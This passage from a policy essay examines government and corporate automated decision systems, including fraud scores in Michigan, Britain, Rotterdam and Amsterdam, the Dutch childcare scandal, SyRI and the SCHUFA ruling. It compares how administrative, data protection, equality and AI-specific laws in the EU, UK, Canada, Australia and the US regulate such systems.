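The agency agreed to refund more than $20.8 million after the review. About 40,000 people had faced false accusations, and some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). A state court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

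### Risk models in Britain and France

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a strong reason to look for errors. It overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

One algorithm at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) selects housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, staff reviewed claims it had rated high-risk and found that two-thirds involved the wrong amount. In full use, however, two-thirds of the high-risk claims were legitimate. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation.

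In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that obtained the data, puts the cost of the pointless checks at about £4.4 million. That is roughly £22 a person, which suggests that most reviews were short, though the group calls them intrusive. A score that is right one time in three does better than the one in the 2% example. MiDAS had a similar share of its findings reversed, but a wrong flag there could lead to a fourfold penalty.

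DWP also uses machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which help new claimants who can't wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an assessment of the model's fairness. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* says the model is reportedly three times as effective as manual sampling. It has saved £4.4 million since 2022, the same amount that the unnecessary housing benefit checks cost and little compared with what DWP pays out.

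An internal analysis in February 2024 found that the model selected people at different rates depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality. The differences were statistically significant, but DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more, as does whether the groups make false claims at different rates. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* calls the bias consistent and says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

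DWP has tried to limit the effect of a flag. It mixes randomly chosen requests with the high-risk ones, and staff don't know which are which or that a model was involved. According to DWP, someone who is refused an advance can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their claim. These safeguards wouldn't remove a bias in the selection, and even a short delay can hurt someone who needs money immediately. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a UK body that protects the rights of European citizens after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality, sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter without further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

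France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that campaigners were taking the agency to court in 2025, claiming that the algorithm discriminates against people with disabilities or low incomes. Without an audit, CNAF has little evidence to answer that claim.

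### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used machine learning from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Its model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person and corrected some of the earlier trees' errors. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some had to hand over documents, and investigators searched the homes of others. Small errors sometimes led to large repayment demands or the loss of benefits.

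The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If 21% of recipients had broken a rule, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 rule-breakers, and 1,000 investigations chosen by the model would find about 315. The other 685 or so people the model selected would be investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since the model does better than chance, but the gain is modest for such an elaborate system.

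Braun and colleagues obtained the model and tested it by changing one characteristic at a time. When they recorded everyone as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they recorded everyone as fluent. Recording everyone as a woman rather than a man raised the number flagged by a quarter. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

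Braun and colleagues couldn't compare error rates between groups, so their tests don't show how many of the extra flags were wrong. But being flagged more often is itself a burden when most investigations find nothing. Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model singled out certain groups, but confirmed that it never used the code. The city paused the system in 2021, after changing the inputs four times without getting rid of the bias.

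### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's new system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation without the bias of the city's earlier and much simpler "Fraud Scorecard", which counted a person's gender, neighbourhood, education and children as risk factors. The city chose a type of machine learning designed to be easy to explain, left out gender, nationality and age, and cut the inputs to 15. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights.

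The first version was still biased against people without Dutch citizenship, although the size of the bias depends on the measure. The percentages in the table come from Lighthouse Reports.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
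| Share of applicants without a problem who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications deserved an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, equalizing one measure usually widens the gap on another.

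The city decided to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, because anyone wrongly flagged would face a needless investigation. It gave some past cases more weight than others in training, until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Neither result held up in a live pilot in summer 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Part of the problem was that more than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily the new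 bias.

Amsterdam stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's tests had shown that the caseworkers, like the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, objected that returning to a biased process was also a decision. His objection is reasonable, but the pilot gave the city no evidence that the model would do better than the caseworkers.

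### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal looks like the best evidence for watching complex systems, because it involved a learning model. The tax authority introduced the model in 2013 to help choose which parents to check. It used non-Dutch nationality as an input, and its self-learning part led it to focus on poorer households, according to Amnesty International. The Pulitzer Center reports that nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, were falsely accused of fraud. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

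Much of that debt came from a repayment rule that would have applied no matter how the authority had selected the parents. The rule treated the benefit as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose a whole year's payments.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parent could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would cover 80% of the €9,500 the parent could account for, which is €7,600, so the parent would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay all €8,000, twenty times as much.

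In this example the rule accounts for 95% of the demand. A perfectly accurate model would not have helped, because the parent's paperwork did have a gap. The rule's share across the whole scandal is harder to estimate, since some parents had done nothing wrong. The authority also had other ways of selecting people, and Braun and colleagues note that how large a role the model played remains unclear. The model mainly affected who was checked, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory even before anyone had to repay money.

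### The tool and what follows a flag

The more complex of these systems were not always the more harmful. MiDAS drove people into bankruptcy using rules simple enough for a clerk to follow, while Smart Check was trained on data and ended after a few months. But the agencies differed in size, in the laws that applied to them and in how long they used their systems, so comparisons within a single agency are more informative.

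In Michigan, the same software started every case, and the reversal rate was 85% without an investigator and 44% with one. In Amsterdam, a model replaced caseworkers in the first screening while the follow-up stayed much the same, and the share of flags that led to a real problem barely changed. Neither comparison was a proper experiment, and Amsterdam's covered only a few months. Together they suggest that changing what happens after a flag can do more to prevent false accusations than changing the tool that raises it.

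The tool still matters. Rotterdam's model would have found about 105 more breaches per 1,000 investigations than random selection, and an agency could use that gain to investigate fewer people. The tool also affects who is wrongly flagged, as Amsterdam's shifting bias shows. Officials could trust a complex model too much and drop human checks, but in these cases the agency that had laid off a third of its staff used simple rules.

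An oversight rule triggered only by machine learning would have covered Rotterdam's model and Smart Check, but it would probably have missed DUO's profile and MiDAS, which together led to tens of thousands of accusations.

### What complexity adds

Complexity makes stand-ins for ethnicity harder to find. DUO's three inputs allowed only 160 combinations, so auditors could list each one with its share of students with a migration background. If each of Rotterdam's 315 inputs had been a yes or no, there would have been more than 10^94 combinations. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. The city tried to remove stand-ins after an outside audit, but some remained, according to Pulitzer Center. Having few inputs didn't protect DUO's students, though, because nobody checked the combinations this way for more than a decade.

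It also makes a decision harder to explain. Rotterdam recorded each person's language as a number. Its model flagged the many people with the code 0 more often than others, and the city admitted that it didn't know what the code meant. MiDAS didn't give people reasons either, and its notices stated only the sums they owed. But an official who opened Grifka's file could have seen that the system had spread his wages over weeks when he wasn't working. An official in Rotterdam would have had to trace one person's score through 500 decision trees, and might still have found nothing that the person could dispute.

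A learned model can pick up a pattern that no official chose. Rotterdam trained its model partly on cases that began with anonymous tips or with campaigns against particular groups, so the model may have learned whom people had suspected as well as who had broken the rules. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and young people received higher scores. The people who designed DUO's profile were also prejudiced against certain students, but anyone who read the formula could see that it gave vocational courses a higher factor.

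Finally, a learned model can change between tests. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the last version kept only 70% of the inputs in the first. Amsterdam's model passed its fairness test, then showed the opposite bias on new applicants a few months later. DUO's formula stayed much the same from 2012 to 2023, so an audit from 2012 would still have described it fairly well in 2023. A city that uses a learned model has to keep repeating the test while the model is already affecting people.

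## Whether other law already covers simple systems

The case for a narrow AI law depends partly on whether other law already stops simple software from hurting people. Administrative law, data protection law and equality law apply to hand-written formulas as well as neural networks, but they differ in whom they bind and how much they require before a system is used.

| Area of law | Main requirement | Before harm | After harm |
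|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law | A public body needs a legal power, evidence and a fair procedure | No general duty to test a system | A tribunal or court can cancel the decision |
| EU data protection law | Significant decisions without human involvement need a legal ground and safeguards | Impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data | Complaints, fines and court cases |
| Equality law | No unjustified disadvantage for a protected group | British public bodies must consider equality when they act | Claims by the people affected |

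### Administrative law

An agency that demands money from someone needs a legal power to do so and evidence that the person owes it, and it normally has to let the person respond. These requirements apply however the agency calculated the debt. In 2019, Australia's Federal Court declared the Robodebt demand against Deanna Amato invalid without having to decide whether averaging her income, the method used to calculate the debt, was AI.

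The orders came more than four years after DHS, Australia's welfare agency, began using the new approach, because administrative law works mostly through challenges to decisions an agency has already made. A challenge also usually settles only one person's case, so each time a tribunal rejected averaging, DHS could accept the loss and keep averaging everyone else's income.

If an agency raises 100,000 false debts of A$2,000 each, and 3% of the people billed appeal and win, the agency gives up A$6 million and keeps A$194 million. Appeals on that scale give it little financial reason to change its method.

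Administrative law also does little for someone whom a bank refuses, since it mainly binds public bodies.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law covers companies as well as governments. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

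The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

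In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. **There is a decision.** The word is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. **The decision rests solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score therefore counts as a decision itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so, and the lender might have that duty but lack the information. The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the law by saying that its software only assists.

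None of the conditions mentions a technique. A points table, a logistic regression and a neural network would all meet them if a lender followed the result in almost every case, although only the neural network is certain to count as AI under the EU's AI Act.

The CJEU also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A government can use the last exception for its own systems, but the judges said the safeguards must then include appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. These duties apply before the first decision, but they are general and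 nobody has to approve the system.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a token review, so a decision is still covered if an official simply approves every score. A decision that follows a real investigation probably isn't covered, so it is unclear whether Article 22 applies to the many fraud scores used only to choose whom staff will investigate. The same rule in Australia might have covered Robodebt's online cases but not the 100,000 in which staff applied the same method by hand.

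Regulators can enforce the rule against simple software. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically suspending drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Blocking everyone below a certain rating needs no machine learning. The authority found that Uber had permanently blocked some low-rated drivers. Uber has appealed and denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

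### Equality law

Equality law forbids organisations from treating people worse because of characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. It also generally forbids neutral-looking rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. The Dutch student finance agency's fraud score, which left out ethnicity but used proxies for it, raised this problem.

The people affected can seldom see such a disadvantage. Suppose a score flags 10% of one group and 20% of another. An advice centre that followed 50 people from each group would expect five flags in one and ten in the other. But a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the score flagged both groups at the same rate. An agency with thousands of records could check whether the difference was real in an afternoon if someone made it do so, but in the Dutch case more than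 a decade passed before anyone did.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 gives agencies some reason to check their systems for unequal effects, because it requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality in their work. The duty applies before a system harms anyone, whatever technique the system uses. But it does not prescribe a test, and an agency that has properly considered a disadvantage may still go ahead if it can justify doing so.

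### The SyRI judgment

In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the rules for a fraud-detection system without requiring proof that it had wrongly accused anyone. The system, SyRI, combined records from bodies such as local councils, benefits agencies and the tax authority, and could draw on 17 categories of data. Each warning sign added points to a person's score, with rarer signs adding more, and anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts then decided whether to issue a report marking the person as worth investigating.

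Civil society groups, later joined by a trade union, argued that the government was using deep learning, a form of machine learning based on large neural networks. The government replied that SyRI compared existing records using a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court said it could not check this because the government would not disclose the warning signs or the model, fearing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

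The judges assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, although the law left room for it, and still ruled against the government. They accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. They objected that:

- people couldn't find out how the model worked, and nobody had to tell them that it had flagged them
- the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and outsiders couldn't check whether it was treating poverty or a migration background as a sign of fraud
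- no independent body reviewed a project's use of data before it began
- the government had carried out one impact assessment for the law as a whole, before the GDPR applied, and none for individual projects

General law could therefore reach a system that may have been quite simple. But Dutch courts had earlier let agencies match a limited set of records to choose whom to inspect, and the judges distinguished SyRI from those cases partly by the amount and variety of its data. A scheme that compared only two sets of records, as Robodebt did, might have passed the same test. The judges left open whether Article 22 applied, and they didn't order the government to reveal the model.

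### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The UK regulator describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

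The new rules still cover every technique, but they rely more on people to challenge decisions. Most people in Robodebt's 2015 pilots never contacted DHS, so a right of challenge would have done little for them. The new rules probably differ less from EU law for benefits than for some private decisions, because a government could already pass a law authorising its own systems.

Much of the detail is unsettled. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance from March 2026, will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on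 the subject as "forthcoming".

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia had an unusually strong reason to write new rules for simple systems. The Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. According to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*, the framework would give people a clear path to a review and require agencies to be more open about how and why they automate decisions. Recommendation 17.2 proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

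The government accepted the first recommendation in 2023, but this committed it only to considering a framework, as Brookes notes in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. According to the Australian Labor Party's *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government also promised money to develop a framework, more funding for the Ombudsman and the return of the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The council had already advised on automation in administrative decisions in a 2004 report, more than ten years before Robodebt.

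A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney argued in *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) that Australia needed legal reform to prevent another Robodebt. In August 2025, the Attorney-General's Department was still "considering" a framework, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On its consultation page, the department still describes carrying out recommendation 17.1 as future work.

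A smaller reform, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require agencies and companies covered by the Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use in those decisions. The duty isn't limited to AI, so it would have covered Robodebt's averaging.

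However, DHS could have complied with this duty and still sent out every false debt. A privacy policy describes decisions in general, so it wouldn't have told anyone that software had calculated their particular debt. The duty also doesn't require an agency to test its method or confirm that the method is lawful.

### Late remedies and advance duties

The law's record against these systems is better than its critics sometimes suggest, but it is slow.

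| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015: staff begin the new approach | November 2019: debts based solely on averaging end | 4 years 4 months |
| SyRI | January 2014: its legal basis takes effect | February 2020: court strikes down the rules | 6 years 1 month |
| SCHUFA | October 2018: OQ complains to a regulator | December 2023: CJEU interprets Article 22 | 5 years 2 months |
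| Uber | 2018: earliest incidents | October 2026: fine announced, now under appeal | About 8 years |

The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* points to an even longer delay in the UK, where the Post Office took more than two decades to correct its misplaced confidence in its Horizon accounting software. Faults in the software led to wrongful convictions of people who ran Post Office branches. English courts made the problem worse by presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

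When software repeats the same mistake every day, a delay in stopping it harms more people. Robodebt reached roughly 433,000 people. If it had reached them at an even pace, it would have added more than 8,000 a month, and ending it a year earlier would have spared about 100,000 people an unlawful demand.

Legal remedies also require someone who can pay for them. The average Robodebt demand was about A$4,070, and a lawyer's bill could easily exceed that. Groups can share the cost, as they did in the SyRI case, but they may get little of it back. That case lasted almost two years, and the Hague court ordered the government to pay the winners €3,250.51. This included €1,900.50 for lawyers, which would cover less than ten hours of work at €200 an hour.

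A duty to test software in advance would address some of this. DHS had years of files that its staff had investigated properly, so it could have run the averaging formula on 200 of them and compared the results. If averaging had produced a debt in 40 cases where staff had found none, DHS would have known, before sending any letters and without anyone having to sue, that this probably happened in 15% to 26% of such cases.

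But agencies can reduce advance duties to paperwork. The officials who gave Cabinet a false description of Robodebt could have put the same description in an impact assessment. Even sincere organisations do such work badly. The UK regulator examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found critical deficiencies in their safeguards and risk assessments, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

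Enforcing existing law may therefore do more good than creating another category of regulated software. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* criticised the Australian government's paper for concentrating on legislation and neglecting enforcement and accountability. The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and ended with a very large fine, and Uber has stopped the conduct. In Britain, by contrast, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that campaigners had accused the data protection regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints. A regulator in that position can't do much with a new category of systems unless it also gets more staff.

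Enforcement works best when people know that a system has affected them. Uber's drivers noticed when they couldn't work, but the people SyRI flagged might never have found out. Regulators need organisations to notify people and record the rule they applied, without waiting for a complaint. The same submission that called for more enforcement also called for a framework that goes beyond administrative law and isn't limited to AI.

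General law covers both points tables and neural networks, so a supporter of a narrow AI law also has to explain why it is enough only for the points tables. The opacity of neural networks is part of the explanation, but the judges in The Hague couldn't examine a supposedly simple decision tree either, because the government kept it secret.

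## Criteria that follow harm more closely

Courts and regulators stopped Robodebt, SyRI and Uber's suspensions only years after the software began affecting people. To trigger oversight earlier, rules must rely on facts that officials can establish before launch or soon after. The cases so far suggest seven such facts, none of which depends on whether the software learns.

| Criterion | How to measure it | Warning sign |
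|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Largest loss to one person, as a share of income; days needed to undo it | A debt worth months of benefit |
| Number of people and speed | Decisions a month; months before anyone would notice a fault | A national launch with no pilot |
| Who must prove an error | What happens to someone who doesn't reply | Silence counts as agreement |
| Check by a person before the decision takes effect | Minutes per case; evidence the reviewer can obtain; share of planted errors caught | Staff approve almost everything |
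| Ease of appeal | Cost and length; whether collection stops in the meantime | The agency takes the money first |
| Vulnerability of those affected | Share who are poor, ill or unable to use the website | Most live on benefits |
| Validity of the inference | Share of adverse results that a full investigation confirms | Nobody has compared results with known cases |

Officials can answer several of these questions from the procedure manual. A plan for Robodebt, for example, would have shown that a person who ignored a letter got a debt, whatever the formula was.

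Speed matters because of how long a fault can last:

people wrongly affected = decisions a month × share that are wrong × months until someone stops it

At 10,000 decisions a month, a system that is wrong 2% of the time affects 200 people if the agency notices within a month. A system that is wrong only 1% of the time affects 3,600 people, 18 times as many, if the agency takes three years to notice.

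The number of appeals is a poor measure of error, since someone who doesn't appeal may have received a correct decision or may never have seen the letter. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An agency can learn more by fully investigating a random sample of unappealed cases.

Estimating the error rate of adverse decisions requires a fairly large sample. If staff check 100 decisions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Across 50,000 adverse decisions, that would be 1,500 mistakes. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 1,000 would lower that figure to about 150.

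Vulnerability is harder to measure, because an agency may have to handle sensitive data to find out whom a system hurts. The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let more providers and deployers of AI use such data to check for bias when strictly necessary. The amendments don't require anyone to check, and an agency that uses a hand-written formula would need another legal basis for using the data.

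### What a human check is worth

Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight, and its record is poor. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, or override it when it is right. He also thinks the requirement itself does harm, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a bad algorithm and leaves front-line staff to take the blame.

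Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public could then review and reject the plan before the system went into use.

Michigan's figures only partly support his argument. Findings handled by an investigator were often wrong, but much less often than fully automated ones. In Robodebt, human review protected people only while staff asked employers for pay details. A reviewer who has only the information the software used can do little except approve its result.

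An agency could test its reviewers by mixing 50 cases with known mistakes into their normal work. If they catch 15, the agency should assume that about 70% of the software's errors will reach people. A regulator could lighten the duties on a system when its human review has been tested this way, but a reviewer's sign-off alone shouldn't exempt the system from the rules.

### Canada's questionnaire

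Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decisions since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make a decision about a client or an assessment related to that decision. According to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, the now common practice of grading duties by risk began with Canada's scheme.

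The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the technique doesn't matter. Hand-written rules, regressions and neural networks can all fall under the directive, even if they only give a score or summary to an officer who makes the final decision. Opening an investigation into someone counts as a decision, so fraud scores are covered.

The exclusions are more troubling. The directive leaves out:

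- systems in test environments
- systems from before April 2020, unless a department significantly modifies them
- plain calculations, and clear criteria that come straight from a law or regulation
- the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute exempts it

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened inside a tax authority, and Canada's tax authority also pays child benefits. The exclusion for calculations is a problem for cases like Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26. The directive ought to apply to that step, because no law told officials to do it and it replaced an investigator's judgement about what someone had earned. But the step is plainly a calculation, so a department that wanted to avoid the questionnaire could argue that the exclusion covers it.

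The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from May 2026, gives these maximum scores:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
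| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A score of up to 25% of the 169 points puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Before the June 2025 amendments, the directive required outside experts to review systems at Level II and above, and a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board.

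The algorithm section can add only 15 points, so a formula and a neural network that do the same job should score fairly close together, as one would want from an effect-based trigger. The scoring method is less satisfactory because the questionnaire adds its points, whereas risk is the product of likelihood, severity and the number of people affected. A system with the maximum points for both decision and impact, and none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in Level II, defined by the secretariat as "moderate impact".

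No real system would score zero everywhere else, since any system that seriously affects people is likely to use personal data. But a scheme that matches two sets of records and does one division might score few points for its data and algorithm.

Good safeguards can also lower the level. The 41 questions about safeguards are worth 77 points, and a department that gets at least 80% of those points takes 15% off its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but with 62 its score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. The earlier text did not require a person to make the final decision at that level.

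Two further details favour the department. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on questions about risk, ignorance makes a system look safer. New South Wales instead told unsure officials to assume that the risk was there. The directive also describes the levels partly by whether the effects are reversible. A false debt is technically reversible because the government can refund it, so an official could in good faith have put Robodebt at Level II.

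Evidence that departments use the scheme is easier to find than evidence that it works. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the federal police and the employment, transport and veterans' departments have assessed systems under it. The questionnaire also keeps growing. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards.

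Compliance was enough of a concern that the 2024 review aimed to increase and verify it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which proposed signed reports from departments. Compliance alone would not show whether Canadians now get fewer wrong decisions. That would require comparing error rates before and after assessment, or between assessed and exempt systems.

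### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU also considers effects, but only for software that meets its definition of AI. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Specific entries include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and reclaiming those benefits, which Robodebt did. Another is evaluating what students have learned, which England's exam grading system did.

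Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment
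- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The European Commission wants regulators to read these exemptions narrowly. They never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so a machine-learned fraud score could hardly qualify. Under the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report (2026), a provider also can't escape the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". That is a sensible answer to Green's objection.

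The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. In July 2026 the European Union shortened that entry but rejected the idea of dropping registration for exempt systems. Outsiders can therefore at least find out that a company has claimed an exemption.

None of this has been tried yet, because the duties for Annex III uses do not start until 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices follow on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

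### American rules for agencies and businesses

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

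This approach has survived a change of government. Bello y Villarino and colleagues note that the principles behind the earlier federal rules remained largely in place after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. But the memorandum doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a federal version of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system.

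California's privacy regulator did not include that exclusion in its 2025 rules on automated decision technology. The rules apply to technology that uses personal information and computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. They can cover a spreadsheet if it makes the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to start telling people about it in advance, explaining its results on request and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The rules bind businesses, not public agencies, so they would not have covered any of the government schemes.

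The four schemes differ most in how they treat hand-written rules and human involvement.

| Scheme | Applies to | Covers hand-written rules? | If a person makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Yes, apart from plain calculations and clear legal criteria | Still covered |
| EU high-risk list | Public bodies and companies | No | Usually still covered |
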